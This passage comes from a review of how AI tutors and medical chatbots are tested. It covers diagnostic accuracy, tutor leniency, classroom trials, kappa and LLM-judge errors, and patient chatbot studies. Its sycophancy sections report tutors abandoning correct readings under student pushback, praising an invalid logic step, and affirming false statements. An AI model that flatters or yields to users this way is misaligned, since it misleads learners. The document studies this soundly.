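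Both of the troublesome questions test a procedure. When they were included, the odds that a correct answer came from flawed reasoning were 5.6 times as high for procedural questions as for conceptual ones. The odds were equal without those two questions, so procedural questions in general were not the problem. The problem depends on the numbers in the question, which a question writer can check in advance by applying each known wrong rule to see whether any gives the correct answer.

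Imran and Bulathwela then tested how well models could find the flawed reasoning. They trained a small model, T5-small, on labelled Eedi responses. The others were general LLMs prompted with written instructions.

| Model | Sound reasoning passed | Wrong answers flagged | Correct answers with flawed reasoning flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-small | 95% | 98% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94% | 91% | 84% |
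| Llama-3.3-70B | 68% | 89% | 82% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55% | 74% | 84% |

T5-small had mostly learned to check answers, a shortcut of the kind that perturbation tests expose. An exploratory analysis of which words influenced its predictions also suggests this, since the answer had more influence than the explanation in missed cases and less in caught ones. A detection rate means little by itself. Llama-3.1-8B matched Gemini's 84%, but it also flagged 45% of the students whose reasoning was sound.

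The 84% comes from 61 test cases, so Gemini's true detection rate could plausibly be from 72% to 91%. It also depends on the instructions, which told the models to look out for correct answers with bad reasoning. With a prompt taken from earlier research, Gemini caught only 59% of the same cases, hardly more than T5-small. A company that runs a strong model with ordinary tutoring instructions therefore can't assume that the model will notice these errors. Newer models may do better, but the problem also occurs outside the two Eedi questions. When Gemini 3 Flash checked model-written solutions to competition mathematics problems, it detected 93.5% of the flawed solutions that had a wrong final answer and 83% of those that had a right one.

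### False alarms per genuine detection

A school that used Gemini to screen students' work would also want to know how many students it would flag wrongly. The number of false alarms for each genuine detection is:

(false-alarm rate × responses to which it applies) ÷ (detection rate × correct answers with flawed reasoning)

Gemini would detect 83.6% of the 343 cases, or about 287. It passed 94% of the correct answers with sound reasoning, so its false-alarm rate is 6%. The number of false alarms depends on which responses that rate is applied to.

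| False-alarm rate applied to | Responses | False alarms | Per genuine detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every response except the 343 | 20,621 | 1,237 | 4.3 |
| Only correct answers with sound reasoning | about 12,580 | 755 | 2.6 |

Imran and Bulathwela give a ratio of about 4.3, which matches the top row. But that row includes wrong answers, where the student did have a misconception and a flag would be correct. They also measured the 6% only on correct answers with sound reasoning. The lower figure, 2.6, is therefore the better estimate for a screen that looks for flawed reasoning behind correct answers.

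Suppose 30 students answer ten questions each. About five of the 300 responses will be correct answers with flawed reasoning. The screen will catch four of them and wrongly flag about eleven students' sound work. If a flag makes the tutor ask a follow-up question, such as (−5) − (−8), about eleven students will get an unnecessary question. If it makes the tutor tell students their reasoning is wrong, the screen will confuse more students than it helps.

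The ratio of false alarms to genuine detections also depends on the question. If one in ten correct answers to a particular question rested on flawed reasoning, the same error rates would give a ratio of about 0.65. It makes sense to screen only the questions where a known wrong rule gives the right answer, but it makes more sense to change the numbers in those questions so that the rule gives a wrong answer.

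### Sound reasoning that the tutor didn't expect

A tutor may also reject good work because it differs from the model solution. Yasir, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confirming Correct, Missing the Rest*, tested for this with logic proofs, where a program can list every valid next step. They took 516 unfinished proofs from an undergraduate course and sorted possible next steps into three kinds. An optimal step shortens the remaining route to the conclusion. A valid but suboptimal step follows the rules without shortening the route. Any other step is incorrect, including one that reaches a true statement but cites the wrong rule.

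Seven LLMs each played a student and wrote a next step for all 516 proofs. Each then acted as a tutor and judged its own steps three times, with a different amount of information about the expert solution each time, for a total of 10,836 judgements. The models recognised optimal steps almost perfectly but did much worse on steps that were not optimal.

| Model | Valid but suboptimal steps rejected | Incorrect steps accepted |
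|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 39% | 29% |
| o3 | 41% | 30% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 13% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17% | 69% |
| Qwen-3-32B | 55% | 28% |
| Mistral-Large | 26% | 54% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 91% | 6% |

Much of the difference between the models is in how lenient they were. Llama accepted few incorrect steps because it rejected nearly every step except the optimal one, and Gemini did roughly the opposite. One of them would have earned an excellent score on a test that scored only one kind of step.

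Showing the tutor the full expert solution made almost no difference. Yasir and colleagues conclude that the models compared the student's step with the expert's instead of checking whether the rules allowed the student's step. The proof contained everything needed for that check, so these errors are comprehension failures.

The study probably makes tutors look worse than they now are, because all seven models are old and each judged steps it had written itself. A model that misapplies a rule as a student seems likely to approve the same mistake as a tutor. The table also can't rank the models, since each judged a different set of steps. The bias towards a tutor's own preferred route may still be general. *MUSE* (2026) found that when four LLM programming tutors opened by suggesting a particular solution, they favoured brute force, and only 13% to 19% of their openings proposed the most efficient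 approach.

Yasir and colleagues also had two people rate samples of the written feedback. It scored lowest on pinpointing the error and on telling the student what to do next. In one case, the student turned "not (not G and B)" into "G and B", which doesn't follow. One tutor replied, "Great job applying double negation here!" Another, which had seen that reply and the expert solution, called the step a good attempt and suggested using a different rule first. The suggested rule was right, but neither tutor told the student that the original step was invalid.

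Current models notice plain errors far more reliably than older ones. In *TutorGym* (2025), none of four models from 2024 could identify even half of students' incorrect steps. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, on engineering problems about the forces in trusses, the triangular frameworks used in bridges and roofs. A program inserted one error into a correct solution, and every model found the error and named the right step at least 90% of the time.

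These near-perfect scores cover only part of the tutor's task. The errors were nearly always in step 1 or step 2, and the solutions were far tidier than real homework. Apostolakis and colleagues scored whether a model found the faulty step but did not grade its explanation, so a model could pass without identifying the student's idea. They also excluded two problems because the inserted error would not have changed the result. That was reasonable for their purpose, but it removed the cases where flawed reasoning leads to a correct answer.

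### Tutors that give way to the student

A tutor may read the work correctly and then abandon that reading when the student objects. Apostolakis and colleagues gave the same thirteen models correct solutions and a message from a student who was sure there was a mistake. The student said friends, the professor and the textbook's answer key all had a different result, and asked the tutor not to say the work looked right.

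On problems they had already solved themselves, Gemini 4 Argon rejected the student's correct solution 1.6% of the time and GLM-5.3-Flash 50% of the time. A model's skill at solving the problems did not reliably predict whether it would confirm correct work. GPT-5.6 Sol had the second-highest solving score, 95.5%, but confirmed the student's correct work only 78% of the time.

The study didn't include a neutral request to check the same correct work, so some of these rejections may have had nothing to do with pressure. The student's message also gave the AI tutor some reason to look again, as a human tutor might after hearing that the professor and the answer key disagreed. But a truss problem has a definite answer that the tutor can work out, so looking again should have confirmed the solution.

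Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, tested the opposite situation, in which the student defends a misconception. They built short dialogues around 360 misconceptions in six subjects. In each dialogue, the student states the misconception, the tutor replies, and the student pushes back in one of three ways. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each endorsed or blurred the misconception in about 14% of their final replies, but they did so under different kinds of pressure.

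| What the student does | GPT-5.2 gives way | Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Uses advanced terms that don't fit the lesson | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| Cites notes or a teacher | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Asks not to be told they are wrong | 18.1% | 8.9% |

GPT-5.2 gave way to appeals to authority about as often when the student sounded tentative as when the student sounded certain. Claude was most vulnerable to a tentative student who used advanced terms, giving way in 27% of those cases. The overall rate of 14% is probably too low, because a human check of 98 replies that both automated judges had passed found ten more failures.

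A tutor that gives way to pushback has misunderstood the student only if the pushback changed its reading of the student, not if it agreed just to please. Kasneci and Kasneci scored only the final reply, so their rates may also include tutors that never recognised the misconception. Apostolakis and colleagues come closer to separating the causes because they know which problems each model could solve. If a model solves a problem but rejects the same solution from an anxious student, the cause isn't a lack of engineering knowledge.

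Training can produce a similar fault without any pressure. *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?* (2026) describes tutors that developers had trained to encourage students and had penalised for discouraging comments. These tutors more often affirmed false statements, such as a student's claim that ice freezes at 32°C.

*FIGS* (2026) tested the effect of telling eight recent models to put accuracy first in general conversation. All of them gave in to users less often, but they also became more likely to withhold agreement when the user deserved it. A tutor with the same instruction might start rejecting correct work, so developers need to test it on students who are right as well as students who are wrong.

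### Classroom trials

Results from real classrooms look much better than one would expect from these tests. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial that Google's LearnLM team and Eedi ran with 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five UK schools. LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, drafted 3,617 messages, and expert human tutors approved, edited or replaced each one before the student saw it. They approved 76.4% unchanged or after changing one or two characters, often an emoji. A later audit found five factual errors.

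The trial compared this supervised tutoring both with human tutors working alone and with prewritten hints. The percentages are estimates adjusted for students' earlier performance.

| Outcome | Written hint | Human tutor | Supervised LearnLM | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on retrying the question | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% | 33.3% |
| Correct on any later question in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% | 66.7% |
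| Correct on the first question of the next unit | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% | 25% |

Supervised LearnLM clearly beat the hints. Its 5.5-point lead over human tutors on the next unit is less certain, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +12.4 points.

The trial gives good reason to think that this arrangement helps students, but it hardly tested whether LearnLM could understand them. The results above count only sessions that the platform started after a wrong answer, not those that students requested, so LearnLM didn't have to notice the error. It didn't have to identify the idea behind the error either, because each wrong option in an Eedi question corresponds to a common misconception, and the platform put a description of that misconception in LearnLM's instructions. Eedi's *Launched* describes this signal as what lets a generic model address a particular student's misunderstanding. LearnLM's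 main job was to respond, and human tutors corrected its responses.

An audit for factual errors also misses most misreadings. An AI tutor that tells a student with a deep misconception to look more carefully has misread the student without saying anything false about mathematics. Three of the five errors in the audit, however, concerned the student's answer or the task. In one, LearnLM told a student who had chosen "Impossible" that they had chosen "Certain". Human tutors also changed about 310 messages, or 9% of all drafts, to improve factual or contextual clarity. Some of those changes may have corrected misreadings, but the published categories don't separate these from changes that fixed unclear wording.

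The most common reason tutors edited LearnLM's messages was pacing, often because a student had reached the right answer and wanted to move on. In one case, LearnLM asked the student to explain why the correct option was right, and the human tutor replaced the question with an explanation. The tutors' concern was reasonable, since frustrated students stop trying. But asking a student to explain a correct answer is also how a tutor would find out that the student had reached it by a faulty rule.

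The learning measures have the same weakness. The trial counted a misconception as resolved if the student got any later question in the unit right, which two-thirds of students would do by guessing. Others could do it while still holding the misconception, if their mistaken rule happened to give the right answer for the numbers in the question. Success on the next unit is better evidence of learning, but that unit covers a different topic.

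Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026) is the registered plan for a larger trial, which will follow about 1,200 students and judge the tutoring mainly by a standardised test. This will measure learning better, but it will still be the case that human tutors supervise the AI, the platform identifies the student's misconception for it, and one correct answer to a similar question counts as resolving that misconception.

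#### A tutor without supervision

*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI tutor whose messages reached students without human review. More than 6,000 students in Tennessee, aged roughly 11 to 14, used the mathematics practice platform NUMI for one class period. The platform randomly gave some students an AI tutor and showed the others worked solutions after each mistake. It also randomly required some students in each group to get three questions in a row right before moving on. All were due to take a short test about a week later.

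Among students practising without the AI tutor, the three-in-a-row rule raised the share who reached three correct answers in a row by 28.7 percentage points. A week later, the students given the rule did no better on the test than those who had practised without it. If three correct answers in a row are a poor sign of lasting understanding, the single correct answer used in the Eedi trials is probably a weaker one.

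The AI tutor helped students recover from mistakes in fewer attempts, although they spent longer on each question. Under the three-in-a-row rule, students with the tutor later scored about three points higher than those without it on a question from the first exercise they had practised. That difference was only marginally significant, and there was essentially no difference on the matching question from a topic they had not practised. The evidence is modest but useful because no human tutor was correcting the AI's messages.

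NUMI also avoided some of the difficulty of diagnosis with a hint that offered the student two possible first steps, one correct and one based on a likely misconception. The student's choice gave the tutor information that it would otherwise have had to infer from the answer alone.

A tutor may not need to diagnose a student's errors accurately to be helpful. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) found that explanations tailored to each student's errors produced no detectable gain over generic ones, but students learned more when an LLM tutor stepped in after each error and questioned them until they reached the correct answer. Good questions can lead students to find their own mistakes even if the tutor has misdiagnosed them. Learning gains may be all that matters to a school choosing a product, but they matter less to a developer who wants to know what the tutor will do when a student's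 error is unusual or the answer happens to be right.

A more direct test would be to have the tutor predict the student's next answer. After a student explains (−8) − (−5) = −3 by the faulty rule, a tutor that has identified the rule should predict −3 for (−5) − (−8). A tutor that took the correct answer as proof of understanding should predict 3. A developer can then score the prediction against the student's actual answer, without an expert having to decide what the student meant. Students don't apply their own rules consistently, so the developer would need many such predictions. The developer would also have to compare them with guesses based only on how often students in general give each answer.

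## Deciding who is right about what the student meant

Most tests of a tutor compare its interpretation of what the student meant with a reference label, usually the judgement of human experts, though a test based on predicting the student's next answer does not. Gemini's 84% detection rate for flawed reasoning behind correct answers, for example, depends on what Eedi's raters counted as flawed. Traffic law often provides part of the standard for judging a self-driving car, but there are no comparable rules for deciding what a student meant.

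Experts can also disagree for good reasons. If a student picks 0.35 over 0.4 without explaining why, one teacher may think the student applied the whole-number rule, while another may think the student misread the question. Both readings fit the answer. A tester needs to know how often qualified people agree about such cases before counting a tutor's reading as wrong.

### Cohen's kappa

Suppose two teachers read the same 100 wrong answers and label each one a misconception or a slip.

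| | Second teacher: misconception | Second teacher: slip |
|---|---|---|
| **First teacher: misconception** | 60 | 10 |
| **First teacher: slip** | 15 | 15 |

They agree on 75 answers, but some of that agreement is luck. Both teachers chose "misconception" most of the time, so their labels would often match even if they handed them out at random in the same proportions. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for this:

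κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the raters agree and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. The first teacher labeled 70% of the answers "misconception" and the second labeled 75% that way, so *p*ₑ is 0.70 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.60. Kappa is then (0.75 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or 0.375. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

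Kappa depends on how common each label is. If the teachers had agreed on 40 misconceptions and 35 slips, with the same 25 disagreements, chance agreement would fall to 0.50 and kappa would rise to 0.50. Comparing kappas from studies with different mixes of labels is therefore risky. On a popular scale, values from 0.41 to 0.60 count as "moderate" and values from 0.61 to 0.80 as "substantial", but the cut-offs are based only on its inventors' opinion.

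A high kappa doesn't show that the labels are right. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of raters who define engagement as raising a hand. They will agree almost perfectly but all miss the student who is following quietly. The paper recommends using kappa to find where labels are unclear, instead of as a pass mark for a dataset.

### Three models with the same bias

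In *Agreement Is Not Validity*, Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLMs could tell why a student had gone wrong. They chose 100 segments, each centred on one student response, from transcripts provided by Third Space Learning, which tutors students in mathematics online in the UK and the US. They deliberately included many of the kinds that are hardest to tell apart.

Two researchers independently labelled all 100 segments. They then settled their disagreements by rereading the transcripts and the labelling rules, without seeing the models' output.

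| Label | Meaning | Segments after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual gap | The reasoning shows a wrong mathematical idea | 45 |
| Not applicable | The transcript doesn't contain enough to diagnose the response | 21 |
| Uncertainty | The student says "I don't know" or reports a technical problem | 14 |
| Misattribution | The student uses numbers or context from another problem | 8 |
| Procedural slip | The method is right but the student carries it out wrongly | 6 |
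| Operator selection | The student picks the wrong operation, such as multiplying instead of dividing | 6 |

The three models received the same rules, 17 worked examples, and the dialogue up to the response. Each model labelled every segment three times, and the team took the majority label.

| Comparison | Kappa |
|---|---|
| The two human raters, before discussion | 0.588 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra and the settled labels | 0.524 |
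| Claude Opus 5 and the settled labels | 0.559 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash and the settled labels | 0.597 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.755 |
| GPT and Claude | 0.770 |
| GPT and Gemini | 0.781 |

The models agreed with each other much more than with the settled labels. If their errors had been unrelated, they would have agreed with each other less than with the labels. Suppose two models each match the settled label on 70 of 100 segments, and their errors fall at random across the segments and the five wrong labels. Both will be right on about 49 segments and will give the same wrong label on about 2, so they will agree on about 51. But if both err on the same 30 segments and choose the same wrong label for 20 of them, they will agree on 90.

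A vote among the models can't correct a mistake that most of them make. The three models' majority label scored 0.568, lower than Gemini's own score. A newer Gemini model, set to reason for as long as it could, scored 0.594.

The models overused the label "conceptual gap". It was their most common wrong answer whenever the humans had settled on a different label. The models called 61% of procedural slips conceptual gaps and identified only 22% correctly, although these figures come from just six segments. They also withheld a diagnosis less often than the humans, who settled on "not applicable" for 21 segments, while each model used it for only 9 or 10.

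In one of those segments, the recording became unclear partway through a student's division, so the final answer was lost. All three models diagnosed a conceptual gap. Nobody could tell from the transcript what the student had got wrong, but a competent reader could see that the evidence was missing. It seems fair to call this a comprehension failure, because the models treated an unfinished answer as evidence of what the student misunderstood. A tutor that did the same might reteach an idea the student already understood.

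#### Could the models be right?

The kappas would be the same if the models were right and the two humans had made the same mistake. In one case, the unfinished division supports the humans' reading, and the models' consistent tendency towards a single label looks more like bias than better judgement. Still, the standard comes from two people who at first disagreed on 29 of the 100 segments, and for some of these the final label may be only one of two defensible readings. If most of the models' apparent errors fell on those 29 segments, the evidence against the models would be weaker.

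The study also doesn't show that a model is worse than one human rater. The models matched the settled labels about as well as the two human raters' first labels matched each other. This comparison is imperfect because each rater's first labels probably matched the settled labels better than they matched the other rater's.

The sample is also small. The 95% interval for Gemini's agreement with the settled labels (0.46 to 0.71) slightly overlaps the interval for agreement among all three models (0.67 to 0.85). All the segments came from one platform, and the team deliberately chose difficult ones, so the figures don't describe ordinary lessons. The transcripts also left out the shared screen and the student's tone of voice, which may explain some of the disagreement among both humans and models.

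### LLMs as judges

Shared errors do more damage when one model marks another's work. Developers often use LLMs as judges because human marking is slow and expensive. Thomas and colleagues warn that this can become circular, with one AI's output confirming another's and both repeating the same faulty reasoning.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such errors coincide. In one dataset, 71 models answered the same 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

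Some of this overlap probably comes from the questions. A good exam question has a tempting wrong option, and a mistake in the answer key makes two correct models look wrong in the same way. But a judge that shares a model's mistake will mark it as correct, whatever caused it. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones, because a judge can't give credit for a right answer to a question it gets wrong.

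Using a different kind of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared LLM judges with two models that write no reasoning and give only a probability for each permitted verdict. The material included student essays, chemistry answers and chatbot replies that people had already rated. In all seven sets with graded ratings, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels.

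The team then took the 84 graded verdicts on which Jev, one of the probability models, was most confidently wrong. Three LLM judges gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% expected from each judge's usual habits. A jury of the judges never clearly beat the best single judge.

Here, too, the standard may explain some of the errors. The human raters worked from each data set's original instructions, while the judges read new versions of the criteria, so all the judges may have missed a convention that the raters knew, such as how good an essay must be to earn the top grade. In the sets with several raters per item, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on items the raters had disagreed about.

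### The same dialogues, scored differently

A tester can settle what the student meant and still score the tutor badly. In *Misconception Diagnosis From Student-Tutor Dialogue*, Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) asked human tutors to rate how likely it was that a student held a particular misconception, on a scale of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100. They excluded doubtful cases from the test by keeping only those rated 75 or 100, which left 922 dialogues with 546 different labels.

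One student answered 14 for 7². The human tutor's diagnosis was that the student confused squaring with doubling, and the model's was that the student multiplied the base by the exponent. These two rules give the same answer for any squared number, but a test that requires the exact label counts the model's diagnosis as a miss. Scoring by similarity of wording can make the opposite error and count different diagnoses as a match. In another case, the model's diagnosis was that the student took a line's gradient to be its horizontal change, and the human tutor's was that the student took it to be the point where the line crosses the *y*-axis. The two are worded alike, but the student would need a different explanation for each.

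*MisconceptDialogue* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the scoring rule alone can change a result. Five small LLMs with downloadable weights tutored GPT-5-mini, which played a student with an assigned misconception. After a few turns, the student attempted a new problem, and the tutor succeeded if the student passed. The team scored the same 2,250 dialogues in several ways.

| Scoring method | Students who passed |
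|---|---|
| Exact match with the correct answer | 42.1% |
| Correct number, however the student wrote it | 45.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 75.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite as judge | 78.2% |
| GPT-5-mini as judge | 81.3% |

Exact matching and GPT-5-mini's verdicts differed by 39 percentage points, while GPT-5-mini's pass rates for the best and worst of the five tutors differed by less than 7 points.

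GPT-5-mini passed 949 students who failed exact matching, and failed 67 who passed it. Of these 949 students, 222 had the right number in a form that the matching program didn't accept, which is a weakness of the program. The other 727 failed the number check too, and GPT-5-mini passed them for their reasoning. It had been told to accept a sound grasp of the idea despite an arithmetic slip, and to reject a correct answer based on wrong reasoning. GPT-5-mini therefore estimates whether the misconception has gone, while exact matching records whether the student got the answer.

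Lee and colleagues also compared the judges with people. Three annotators marked 200 of the dialogues, and the kappas between each judge and the annotators' majority verdict ranged from 0.74 to 0.91. The annotators agreed less with one another, with kappas of 0.51 and 0.55 in the two halves of the sample. A very good judge can match the majority more often than the annotators match each other, because a majority verdict cancels out many individual mistakes. If three annotators each make independent errors on 15% of cases, any two of them will agree about 75% of the time, but their majority will be right about 94% of the time.

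This human check is much better evidence that the judges are reliable than their agreement with one another, which could reflect shared errors. But the team filtered the dialogues for quality before people saw them, partly with another LLM, so the judges may do worse on messier ones. In one case, the judge credited a student for comparing two approaches to a problem, although the student had made the original mistake in both.

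A judge's score can also depend on the material the tester gives it. In a related run, GPT-5.4 passed only about 26% to 33% of students when it judged them with mismatched context. With the right context, it passed 78.5% of the students in the 2,250 dialogues, close to GPT-5-mini's figure.

### Tutors with a false diagnosis

Lee and colleagues next asked whether a tutor's success depended on knowing the student's misconception. They compared the five tutors across 530 dialogues in each of three conditions: given the student's actual misconception, given a deliberately wrong one, and tutoring as usual with no diagnosis. The wrong misconception was of the same broad type as the actual one, so a conceptual misconception, for example, was replaced with another conceptual one.

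| Judge | Right diagnosis | Wrong diagnosis | No diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 76.6% | 80.8% | 78.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.3% | 74.5% | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 74.5% | 77.9% | 73.8% |

Tutors given the wrong diagnosis scored slightly higher with every judge, but this is not good evidence that false information helps. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.2 to +8.7 points. When the team repeated the test with the diagnosis at the top of the instructions and told the tutors to address it, the scores were nearly equal, at 82.1% with the wrong diagnosis and 81.7% with the right one. One tutor, Llama-3.1-8B, did 14 points better with the right diagnosis in this second run. That may be a real effect in one model, but it is the largest of five differences, and the other four favored the wrong diagnosis.

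An outcome score therefore may not show whether the tutor understood the student. A developer who saw only a pass rate of about 80% could not tell which tutors had worked from a false account of the student's thinking. The tutors did just as well when they used their own diagnoses, at 81.3%, although in a separate test the best of them picked the right misconception from a list of 55 only 54.5% of the time.

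Lee and colleagues leave four explanations open. The diagnosis may add little to ordinary tutoring, the tutors may have ignored it, the simulated student may recover whatever the tutor does, or the judge may be unable to detect the difference. A tutor might also read the student's work, see that the diagnosis doesn't fit, and rightly disregard it, which would produce the same pass rate.

The simulated student is probably the weakest part of the experiment. It passed 98.1% of the problems without the assigned misconception, but only 6.6% with the misconception and no tutoring, so it did follow its role. But it was a capable model playing a student who didn't know something, and almost any sensible prompting may have been enough to make it stop. Comparing the tutors with one that only asked "Are you sure?" would help to test this.

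Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) give further reason for doubt in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*. They took real chats between students and human tutors on Eedi and had LLMs write the student's next message. When the real student had made an error, models given ordinary instructions reproduced it only about 1% to 3% of the time. Even with a summary of how the student behaved in that dialogue, the rate was 19%. The simulated students also gave too many correct answers and wrote longer messages than real ones. Predicting a person's exact next mistake is hard, and nobody knows how high a perfect simulation would score. Lee and colleagues also told their simulated student which misconception to show, which makes its task easier. But a simulated student that answers correctly too often would hide the kind of difference Lee and colleagues were looking for.

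The tutors were also small, at 7 to 14 billion parameters. Two stronger models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, showed the same large gap between exact matching and LLM judges, but the team didn't give them false diagnoses. The most capable current models may use a diagnosis more effectively, or detect a wrong one more often.

### Building a standard and testing against it

A developer can avoid most of these problems with a few hundred pieces of student work and some teachers' time. At least two teachers, and preferably three, should label each piece independently and write a sentence explaining why. They need to do this before seeing any model's label. Thomas and colleagues report that people can become less accurate when they start from a model's wrong suggestion.

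The sample should include correct work as well as errors. When Lee and colleagues showed their five models more of a dialogue, the models became more likely to call the student wrong. This raised their scores on two sets that contained only wrong responses and lowered them on a set that contained both correct and wrong responses.

Both the teachers and the tutor need a "cannot tell" option. If the teachers agree that a piece of work contains too little evidence for a diagnosis, a confident diagnosis from the tutor counts as a misreading. The developer also has to count how often the tutor chooses "cannot tell" when the teachers could tell, because otherwise a tutor that never gives a diagnosis will score well. Teachers should be able to record a second plausible label and how sure they are.

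Kappa is useful here for finding problems. If the teachers keep confusing two labels, the definitions probably need work, and the developer should rewrite them and test them on fresh cases. An experienced teacher who hasn't seen the tutor's output can then settle the remaining disagreements, giving a written reason for each. Some cases will remain unresolved, and for these the developer can accept either reading, since forcing a single label would hide the ambiguity.

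It helps to report the tutor's errors separately for cases where the teachers agreed from the start and those where someone had to settle a disagreement, because errors in the first group are much stronger evidence that the tutor misread the student. An LLM judge can mark the remaining work if its marks match the teachers' on a sample of the same task and its mistakes aren't all in the same direction.

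The last step is to give the tutor false information and read its reply instead of waiting for the student's score. For the student who chose 0.35 over 0.4 "because 35 is more than 4", the developer adds a note saying that this student believes shorter decimals are always larger. The note can't be right, since that belief would have led the student to choose 0.4. If the tutor explains why shorter decimals aren't always larger, it has followed the note against the evidence. If it asks what the 4 and the 35 stand for, it has probably read the student's explanation. If it suggests placing both numbers on a number line, the developer can't tell whether it followed the note, because that suggestion would suit either belief.

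The developer should repeat the test with a true note and with no note, and have teachers sort the replies without knowing which note, if any, the tutor received. Recorded student work is enough, so no student has to receive a lesson based on a false diagnosis.

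## Testing with real users and real tools: medical advice and software agents

Exam questions and recorded lessons give a system its information all at once. An exam question about a patient includes the age, symptoms and test results that the answer depends on. A real patient may type "throwing up" and leave out a skipped insulin injection, not knowing that it matters. Software agents, in which an LLM issues commands to other programs, face a similar problem. An agent about to change a database doesn't get a full description of it, and has to work out what the database is from the output of its commands.

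A system can score well on complete inputs, even altered ones, and still misread its situation when it has to gather the facts itself. Testers have to include real people or working software in their tests to find such failures.

### Members of the public with a chatbot

The largest such test in medicine is *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), in which an Oxford-led team recruited 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions worth considering.

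Each participant played the patient in up to two scenarios, then chose a course of action and named the medical conditions that led them to choose it. The team randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot, each running a different model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. The team collected 600 responses from each group, and also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

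| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | below 34.5% | below 44.2% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |

People who used a chatbot chose the right course of action about as often as the control group, but the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

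Part of the gap between the models and the people using them may come from the scoring. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, which favours longer answers, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The rest of the gap arose during the conversations. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of them, so roughly 25 points were lost because the model never named one. Even more were lost between the model's suggestion and the participant's final answer.

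To see how this happened, Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out facts needed to identify the condition. One participant with gallstones didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. In 7 of the 16, the participant added symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked.

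The models also made mistakes. Two focused on a minor detail in the user's message, such as "Saudi Arabia". Another recommended calling an incomplete US phone number and then, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number.

In one pair of transcripts, two people told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Only the second person said that the headache had come on suddenly, which is a warning sign of bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o may have been responding to that difference, though Bean and colleagues present the two answers as inconsistent. Even so, a doctor who heard the first message would have asked how the headache began, or sent the patient to hospital anyway, because the three symptoms also fit meningitis.

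The simulated patients, played by GPT-4o, had the same weakness as the simulated students used to test tutors. They did better than people and varied much less, and their success at naming conditions in a given scenario was unrelated to real participants' success. A developer who tested only with them would have missed most of the problem.

### Whose failure it is

A competent doctor asks about what a patient leaves out. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients in which the referral letter and the doctor's interview were enough to reach the eventual diagnosis in 66 cases. So giving advice on abdominal pain without asking where it hurts counts as a comprehension failure for a chatbot, as does a tutor's failure to ask about an answer a student gives without explanation.

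Users caused some of the other losses. One participant held back symptoms to test the chatbot's suggestions, and several asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause.

The chatbot and the participant share responsibility when the chatbot named the right condition but the participant didn't report it. The chatbot had understood the patient but hadn't made the right answer stand out. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were on the doctors' list. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 39% were on the list, so participants chose among the suggestions only slightly better than at random. A developer needs to separate these cases because better questions would help with the first kind of loss and a clearer conclusion would help with the last.

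### ChatGPT Health and the urgency of care

All three models in the Oxford-led study are now old, but a more recent test examined ChatGPT Health, a consumer product OpenAI launched in January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, gave it 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 versions, for 960 responses. Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. Three physicians had set the correct level of urgency for each case.

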